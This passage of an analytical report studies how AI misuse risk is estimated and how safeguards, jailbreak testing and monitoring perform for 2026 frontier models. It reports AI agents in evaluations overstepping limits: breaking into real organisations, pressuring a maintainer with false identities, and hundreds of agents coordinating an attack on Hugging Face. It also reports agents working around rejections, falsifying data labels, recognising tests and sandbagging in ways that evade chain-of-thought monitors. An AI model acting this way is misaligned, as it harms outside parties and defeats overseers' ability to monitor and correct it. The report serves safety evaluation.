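A trial that finds no significant difference can give false reassurance. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim that a model is safe, researchers should show that the effect falls within limits they set in advance. By that standard, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is evidence against a fivefold increase on a typical task, but doesn't rule out a doubling.

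Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to test the AI working alone, which would show how much of the result depends on the person. They measure uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. This ratio makes different tasks easier to compare, but a developer also needs the difference, which Clymer and colleagues use, because a fivefold increase would matter if the starting chance were 1% but may not if it were one in a billion. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

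Researchers could measure p_post directly by giving another group the public product with its safeguards on. But ordinary volunteers would probably be worse at evading safeguards than a motivated attacker, so the safeguards would look stronger than they are. The trial would have to include skilled testers or give participants jailbreaks that such testers had found.

### Risk models that start from a benchmark

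Large human trials can take months, and developers release new AI models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, so that researchers need new trials only for spot checks and worrying cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organization SaferAI, also starts from benchmarks but relies on experts to connect the scores to harm.

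One method divides a danger such as cyberattacks into scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and type of attack. For each scenario, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage. AI can change any of these, so the method does not assume, as Clymer and colleagues do, that the number of attempts stays fixed.

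To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For each of about five tasks, they then ask experts how likely attackers would be to complete a given step using an AI model that could solve that task but none of the harder ones. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times and calculates the risk for each draw, which produces a range of possible totals.

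In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), some of the same researchers had argued for expert judgment, noting that US nuclear regulators also use it. But a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried language models as substitutes. On one scenario, the language models gave much lower estimates than the human experts of how useful AI models with top benchmark scores would be to attackers. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

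The experts' answers apply to an AI model without effective safeguards, because the example question gives a criminal group "full access" to the model. Murray and colleagues account for safeguards when they compare the risk with a limit. The developer works out how strong its mitigations must be to keep the risk below the limit, then measures whether they are that strong. This pairs a capability indicator with a required level of control.

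The paper gives this procedure in outline only, but the worked example can show what the pairing might look like. Suppose the developer will accept at most 0.25 added successes per year:

| Gain in the chance of success per week with the unprotected AI model | Uplift without safeguards | Slowdown the safeguards must cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points | 0.14 | None |
| 0.05 points | 0.41 | 1.3 times |
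| 0.1 points | 1.09 | 2.6 times |
| 0.2 points | 2.45 | 5.2 times |

A benchmark score would place the AI model in one of the table's rows, and a red team would test whether the safeguards cause the required slowdown. A developer that commits to the table before testing can't as easily declare that whatever safeguard strength it finds is sufficient. But the last column assumes that the safeguards slow everyone equally, so they would need to be stronger if they slow some people less than others.

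Murray and colleagues also describe several other approaches from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues measure how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in a cyberattack, after studying more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Measuring cost lets a developer compare what the AI model saves an attacker with what it costs to get past the safeguards. Righetti estimates how much the chance of an epidemic would grow if AI enabled a given share of science students to make a dangerous virus. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide probability ranges, which suit evidence too weak to support an exact figure.

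### False precision

The estimated uplift of 0.18 successes a year depends on several inputs that are guesses. If the true number of attempts were 10 a year, uplift would be 0.02, and if it were 1,000, uplift would be 1.8. Uncertainty about the number of attempts can therefore change uplift by a factor of 100, while the safeguards in the example changed it by a factor of six. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs.

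Expert predictions can be far off. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, surveyed specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They overestimated both the novices and the AI, so a risk estimate based on their predictions would have been too high. One trial isn't enough to tell whether experts usually overestimate.

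Murray and colleagues identify errors that could make their estimates too low. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so they probably understate risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. If testing failed to draw out an AI model's full capabilities, every scenario would look safer than it is. The researchers also have little real-world data to check their results against.

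A developer has to decide about the release even if a numerical risk estimate would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. If it gives no figure, it still acts on some view of how likely harm is, but nobody else can examine that view. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain risk model is generally more useful than none. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make mistakes easier to find. For example, a prediction that damage will increase tenfold is easier to disprove than a prediction of a "significant" increase.

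In aviation, US regulators require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation shows that numerical limits can work, but engineers have far more data on how aircraft parts fail than anyone has on AI-assisted catastrophes.

The uplift model is much better for comparing safeguards than for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every term in the basic formula, so they cancel out when a developer compares two sets of safeguards. In the example, tripling the time removes about 83% of the uplift whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000.

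A developer needs to report how easily its judgment of whether the risk is acceptable could change. In the example, the uplift is 0.18, which is below a limit of 0.25. It would exceed the limit if the safeguards don't delay half of the attackers (0.54), if 50 more people try (0.41), or if there is a one-in-ten chance of a lasting public jailbreak (0.27). More testing could narrow the uncertainty about delays. The number of people who would try is much harder to learn, so the developer should leave a wide margin for it.

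## What have tests of released models shown with safeguards on and off?

Two 2026 model releases came with published results from tests with safeguards on and off. Anthropic released one model in June under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The results come from several deployment configurations, which the companies don't always label clearly.

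### Astra's cyber capability

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

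On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

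These results, like the rest of OpenAI's charts of Astra's cyber skill, are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. Even with that access, Astra fully completed 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. If Astra still refused some requests during the benchmark runs, 31.5% may understate what it can do. OpenAI used a helpful-only version for some biology tests but doesn't describe using one for cyber.

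The strongest evidence for the Critical rating comes from tests in which OpenAI's own security experts had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 subagents, which are extra agents that work on parts of a task. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI describes the tools and reasoning effort used in these tests but not the level of refusals.

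Outside testers also found a large increase in skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges target real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular had sorted them by how hard it expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by Astra |
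|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. On a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for its predecessor. On evasion tasks, their rates were nearly equal, at 52% and 51%.

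Irregular ran these tests in sealed environments without public internet access. For one browser challenge, it switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the attack Astra built would not fully compromise an ordinary browser by itself. Neither Irregular nor OpenAI states which of the model's own safeguards were on. Those safeguards were probably looser than the default, since the default product rarely completes requests to write exploits. The 86 solved challenges are therefore evidence of what Astra can do, but not of what the public can get from it.

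Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts reported success against two hardened ones. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's experts gave the model a lot of time and computing power. Two targets are few for a threshold worded as "many" systems, so the Critical rating depends partly on judgment. But wrongly rating a model Critical leads to stronger safeguards than necessary, which is less dangerous than the opposite mistake.

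### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI first announced that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without explaining which safeguards were on. The system card lists the same two figures among tests that OpenAI ran on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product, so they measure only the model's trained refusals. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's rate is 88.4% to 94.4%.

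The comparison is also biased in Astra's favor. OpenAI generated the requests with attacking models that it had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacker that it had kept out of training, to check that Astra could resist more than the attackers it had trained against.

In biology, the choice of test requests can greatly change a model's refusal rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, refused only 10.3% of the jailbreak requests in the most severe biology category, while Astra refused 98.2%. On a different set of severe biology requests, which included ordinary traffic as well as red-team prompts, OpenAI judged 94.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses safe and 99.8% of Astra's. Readers who saw only the jailbreak figures might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol answered nearly every dangerous biology question.

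In OpenAI's broader cyber safety tests, Astra was not clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On conversations based on real use, Astra scored 0.970 out of 1, slightly below Sol's 0.983. On realistic agent tasks, it scored 0.997, slightly above Sol's 0.985. Most of the improvement in Astra's refusals is therefore in resisting people who try to get around them.

### Astra with its other safeguards on

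In the product, fast classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. They pass relevant conversations to a second model, which can block the answer. For higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause the answer while a separate check runs. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same requests.

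OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would reach all paying ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days, as well as software developers and cloud customers. The system card compares what this default product completes with what the same model completes under Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
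|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

In OpenAI's report, moving from Daybreak Blue to the default safeguards cuts Astra's success rate at writing exploits from 92% to 2.4%. This is the report's clearest comparison of safeguard levels, because the model and the tasks stay the same. Astra is much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but with the default safeguards it completes slightly fewer of these tasks.

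OpenAI designed the tasks to check whether safeguards hinder honest defenders, so the table doesn't show how the default product would respond to someone who disguised a request. The Daybreak Blue column also describes access to Astra that members of that tier still lacked in November.

OpenAI tested the complete system with jailbreaks that people had reported for earlier models and systematic variations of them. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, although Astra had scored 100% on the same benchmark with Daybreak Blue access and no jailbreak. This is good evidence that the default safeguards withstand known jailbreak methods.

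OpenAI's new automated searches did better, finding additional jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, which it then added protections against. OpenAI doesn't report how many jailbreaks it found, how well Astra performed on ExploitBench under these jailbreaks, or how long the new protections withstood further attempts. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time just to run Astra. That was a serious effort, but it doesn't show how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, because OpenAI doesn't report how much of that time went into finding each jailbreak. Its testers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't do.

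Four private organizations also tested the safeguards, using an interface that showed them which layer had blocked a request. A jailbreak counted as a finding only if it got help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much capability the model lost when jailbroken. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria. This is weak evidence that none remain, since OpenAI's own searches did find new ones. OpenAI also doesn't report how many hours, people or attempts the outside testing involved, so outsiders can't calculate what failure rate the result rules out.

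### Biology tests and how to count a refusal

OpenAI rates Astra as High, one level below Critical, for biological and chemical weapons. This means the company treats it as able to give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. The rating depends partly on how OpenAI counts refusals. One test contains 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign of High capability. Astra answered 38 correctly and, judging by OpenAI's adjusted score, refused 16. The same answers support three different scores:

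- 38 ÷ 60 = 63% if a refusal counts as a wrong answer
- 38 ÷ 44 = 86% if refused questions don't count at all
- 54 ÷ 60 = 90% if a refusal counts as a correct answer.

The model scores below the line under the first method and above it under the other two. OpenAI reports both the 63% and the 90%, and uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit. SecureBio, which tested Astra before release with the production classifiers off, leaves refused questions out of its scores. The two organizations can therefore report different scores for identical answers.

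Testing a helpful-only model avoids much of this problem. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra in its tests for the Critical level in biology. On a test of predicting how well certain coronaviruses enter animal cells, that version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42, both far below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.75. On a protein test, the helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, 0.35 to 0.40. Refusals seem to have had little effect on these two results, which makes the conclusion that Astra is below the Critical level in biology more convincing. OpenAI admits that the thresholds are hard to set.

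SecureBio also tested a version with safeguards on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

About one in six requests that should have been refused still got an answer, though SecureBio has pointed out that such answers vary in how dangerous they are. OpenAI expects a novice to need repeated help with many steps, which would give its monitoring many chances to detect misuse. If a project needed 20 answers and each request had an independent 17.1% chance of success, it would take about 117 requests on average. A project that needed only one answer would take about six requests, so the same refusal rate would offer much less protection.

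### One Anthropic model with two levels of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any difference in what their users can do comes from the safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards to measure the underlying model. On tasks such as exploit development, it scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly higher than Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted predecessor.

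Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but had not crossed the company's threshold for new ones. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can therefore be dangerous enough to restrict before its developer believes it has crossed the next threshold.

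With safeguards on, Fable 5's results changed where the classifiers recognized a dangerous subject. The classifiers passed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. On subjects that didn't trigger the classifiers, Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected, but that figure doesn't show how many of the remaining sessions were harmful.

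When a classifier flags a prompt to Fable 5, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, may still answer it, so the fallback protects less against harmful help than a complete block would. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 can also be set to refuse flagged prompts. An evaluator would need to test both settings, because how much help a user gets after a flag depends on which one is in use.

Fable 5 matches Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks only as long as the classifiers aren't bypassed. Anthropic's staff, the UK AI Security Institute and bug bounty participants all tested the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic judged them extremely difficult but not impossible to break. Amazon's researchers later reported a jailbreak.

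Because of these results, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, beginning with members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend critical software. Government decisions also affected access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of US organizations after the US government approved.

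By November 2026, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for a newer version, Mythos 5.2. Some approved security customers can keep their exemption from the 30-day data retention rule for now, so a test under the default rules would not fully reflect their access.

### Comparisons between the two companies

OpenAI's launch page compares Astra's cyber scores with those of Claude models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out that the Claude scores on tests such as ExploitGym come from Mythos, not the public Fable 5.1. OpenAI discloses this only in a footnote. Using Mythos makes sense for comparing the underlying models, since Fable's scores would partly measure its classifiers. But a buyer, or someone worried about public misuse, can't use the table to compare the two public products.

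OpenAI and Anthropic have both run ExploitBench with loosened safeguards, but they scored it differently. OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, with full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded completely. With safeguards off, the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached 11.80 of 16 milestones, or about 74%, averaged over single attempts.

Anthropic's model produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. If every flaw had the same 54% chance of a complete exploit on each run, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be

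1 − 0.46^5 ≈ 0.98, or 98%.

Some flaws are harder than others, so the real figure would be lower. But the scoring method could still account for much of the gap between 74% and 100%, so the two numbers are poor evidence that Astra is the more capable model.

Anthropic labels the configurations more clearly in its November results for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model. On CyScenarioBench, the long attack scenarios that Irregular also gave Astra, Anthropic reports these scores:

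| Model | Configuration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Mythos access | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Without safeguards | 67.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mythos access | 61.7% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's specialized cyber model | 61% |

The Claude models' scores can't be compared with GPT-6 Cyber's, because each company's models faced different tasks, but they are easier to compare with each other. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 outscored even Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users. The safeguards on the Opus models may therefore now matter as much as those on Fable.

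Anthropic gives no Fable 5.2 score for the cyber tests, so readers can't see how much its safeguards reduce the model's performance on them. In the same set of results, only a scientific research test has scores for both versions, with Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point difference suggests that the safeguards hinder ordinary scientists very little. The tasks were legitimate research, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the safeguards would stop an attacker.

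### What outsiders still can't calculate

The Astra results allow a rough range for one kind of misuse. A member of the public who asked openly for help writing an exploit would succeed about 2.4% of the time. Someone who got past the default safeguards completely might do about as well as a Daybreak Blue user, at 92%. If one person in a hundred managed this, the average success rate would be

0.01 × 92% + 0.99 × 2.4% ≈ 3.3%.

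If one in ten managed it, the average would be about 11%. OpenAI has not published an evasion rate that would help an outsider choose between these figures. The 92% is also uncertain, because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse and Daybreak Blue still includes some refusals. Neither average is an estimate of harm, since an exploit that works in a test is only one part of a real attack.

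To narrow the range, an outsider would need to know how long testers spent on the complete system, how many jailbreaks they found, and how much of the model's skill each jailbreak preserved. The best evidence would be one benchmark that the developer ran under the default safeguards, under vetted access, and under the strongest jailbreak its testers had found. OpenAI comes close with ExploitBench but leaves out the scores under its newest jailbreaks. Anthropic's results for Fable 5 show what happens when the classifiers work, and the Mythos 5 results show what the model can do without them, but the chance of a person getting past the classifiers to those capabilities is still unknown.

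OpenAI keeps some details in an internal safeguards report because they might help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of hours it took to find. OpenAI already publishes attack success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on and estimated that 8.5% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar figure for people trying to misuse Astra would let outsiders use a measured rate instead of the guesses of one in a hundred and one in ten.

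## How far can monitoring be counted on when the model itself oversteps?

To assess the risk of people misusing a model, evaluators can measure its capability with the safeguards off and how long testers need to get past the safeguards, then combine the results. This approach fails when the model itself takes unauthorized actions, because its capability affects both measurements. A more capable model can do more damage, and it may also leave a monitor less evidence, for example because it can do more without writing out its reasoning.

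A safeguard's effect on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which agents worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI measured how often the agents caused harm, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, with and without a confirmation policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user.

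| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy removed 57% of the harmful outcomes for Sol. An evaluator who assumed that it would work equally well for Astra would predict a rate of

3.4% × (8.0 ÷ 18.8) ≈ 1.4%,

which is less than half of what OpenAI measured. The policy probably repeats caution that Astra had already learned. A monitor's record with an older model can mislead in the same way.

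### A test has a mitigation level of its own

In the summer of 2026, agents in several capability tests acted against real people and organizations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capability. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

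Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are uncertain because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance had stopped them.

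The activity began on July 25. AISI discovered it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The instructions were partly the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't cover how they could use the internet. Unclear instructions can't be the whole cause, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

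AISI also had some warning. Four days before these runs began, it had announced that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was one of two outside testers to disclose incidents on August 4. The other, Irregular, had meant to keep its tests offline, but that protection failed by accident when a configuration error connected them to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and OpenAI says that its model broke into the site, mistaking it for part of the simulation.

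Anthropic had disclosed similar failures a few days earlier. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing them without the safeguards of its public products, on hard problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Safeguards like those missing from the test then hindered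 Hugging Face's response. Axios reported that the company turned to an open-weight Chinese model after guardrails on US models interfered with its analysis of the attack.

Unlike refusals and classifiers, live monitoring and a way to stop the test don't hide capability, so evaluators have little reason to go without them. Network limits are a harder choice because an agent that can't download tools may look weaker than a real attacker, but one with full internet access can reach people who never agreed to take part.

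AISI is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and it will require its evaluators to justify internet access each time. OpenAI has switched to a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run. A report on a capability test should therefore describe how the test was contained as well as which safeguards the model had.

AISI stresses that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested. That limits what the incident shows about commercial products, but it didn't protect the outsiders the agents contacted. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

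### Would the public safeguards have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's claim that its public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident rests on retrospective testing. In its September announcement, OpenAI doesn't describe the tests or name anyone outside the company who checked them. METR had published its independent investigation six days earlier, but it covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration.

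Retrospective testing could mean playing the recorded activity back through the safeguards to see what they flag, or running the task again with the safeguards on. A replay uses the agents' real actions, but it can't show what they would have done after being blocked. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes kept trying. After a second model rejected a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the rejection 5% of the time, and after barriers such as an access error, it looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs. Running the task again would show how agents respond to being blocked, but the new agents might not behave as the original ones did.

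The claim also depends on what happens after a detection. Suppose the safeguards had a 99% chance of stopping each of the 700 attacking agents. On average, seven would still have got through. But if a single alert shut down the whole test, a much weaker monitor could have been enough. With only a 1% chance of catching each agent, and assuming independent detections, the chance of at least one alert would be

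1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9%.

The alert would still have to come before the damage was done.

The claim could also be true because the production safeguards would have blocked the agents' assignment, without recognizing that an agent had left its proper target. The assignment was to write exploits, which GPT-5.6 Sol rarely does with default safeguards. Blocking it would protect the public from a repeat of this incident, but would be much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop an agent working for approved security staff, for whom Sol usually does write exploits, or one that oversteps during ordinary office work.

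OpenAI's claim is plausible, but an evaluator shouldn't give the safeguards much credit for it yet. OpenAI could support the claim by publishing how many agents the safeguards would have stopped, how soon, and how many harmless runs they would also have stopped. An outside organization could then repeat the test.

### Two tests that rank the models differently

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack something outside its assigned task. The test used the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a decoy target planted in the systems around each one. Breaking into the decoy took substantial effort but was easier than solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 56% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

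OpenAI says the test ran without production safeguards, but also that it ran with safeguards in "observation-only mode", which presumably means they could record an attack but not block it. The 56% therefore reflects Sol's own restraint, not what would happen in the product. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol attacked the decoy in 59.6% of runs and Astra again never did.

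The result is encouraging because OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on decoys built for this test. It had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and the effect seems to have carried over. But the test used only two kinds of planted service, and OpenAI calls the result limited evidence about other tasks.

In a different test of Astra, AISI simulated difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Language models produced the responses to all of Astra's commands, so it couldn't reach any real system. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people install.

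In September, AISI reported that Astra overstepped more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

Astra's system card, which OpenAI had published earlier that month, contains lower figures from AISI. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

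Chance can't explain the difference between 12% and 29.2%, because the 12% has a margin of error of only about three points. AISI may have used a different version of the model, different scenarios or a different definition of an attack, but the figures alone don't show which. It is safest to compare the 29.2% only with the 6.3%, to see the difference between the two models, and the 12% only with the 0.4%, to see the effect of clearer instructions.

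Clearer instructions reduced the attacks about thirtyfold and take very little effort to add, but they aren't a complete safeguard. If the 0.4% rate held in a test with 1,200 agents, about five would still attack an outside target. A user also can't list everything an agent must not do, and Astra sometimes considered the limits of its task in its reasoning and then exceeded them.

Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's decoy test, but nearly five times as likely to attack in AISI's simulations. These results could both be right, because the decoy was a shortcut inside the test equipment, whereas a supply-chain attack takes a long, indirect route through other people's software. Skill may matter too, since Sol might have tried such attacks and failed where Astra succeeded. Astra's rate of overstepping in these tests is 0%, 0.4%, 12% or 29.2%, depending on the temptation and the instructions,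 so no single figure can represent it in a risk estimate.

### When a model recognizes the test

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

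In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it doesn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment because Astra so often recognized the tests.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and it sometimes found genuine errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, AISI's figures overstate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they overstepped. AISI isn't yet certain when the agents in its own incident understood that their actions were real.

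Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Sol in 73 tasks and by Astra in 34, or 53% fewer. "Serious" means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

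Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, the reduction was 57%, so awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain Astra's better result. But a model might recognize a test without mentioning it, which this check wouldn't catch.

A critic objects in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that counts of flags on everyday tasks can't support broad claims about alignment. The objection is strongest for rare disasters, since ordinary coding work gives a model few chances to cause one. The counts are better evidence of how often employees will encounter common kinds of overreach, such as an agent using a password that nobody told it to use.

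### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

These flags depend on a monitor that judges the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehavior, the number of flags will fall even if the behavior stays the same.

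A rough calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior and raises no false alarms. The 73 flags then imply about 81 real cases. For Astra to have just as many, its 34 flags would have to be

34 ÷ 81 ≈ 42%

of the total. Astra's improvement would disappear only if the monitor were less than half as good at catching Astra as at catching Sol. The low rate of overstepping that Anthropic found when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 has the same weakness, because it counts only what the monitoring caught.

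Whether so large a drop is plausible depends on the kind of misbehavior. OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave in several ways and measured how often different monitors noticed:

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | What the monitor could see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy target | Reasoning and actions | Caught every successful attack |
| Secretly solve a hard math problem during coding work | Reasoning and actions | Always caught it |
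| Sabotage a replica of OpenAI's systems | Reasoning and actions, with a very sensitive monitor | Missed almost nothing |
| Deliberately do badly on a knowledge test and hide it | Reasoning only | Caught less than 11%, compared with nearly 100% for Sol |
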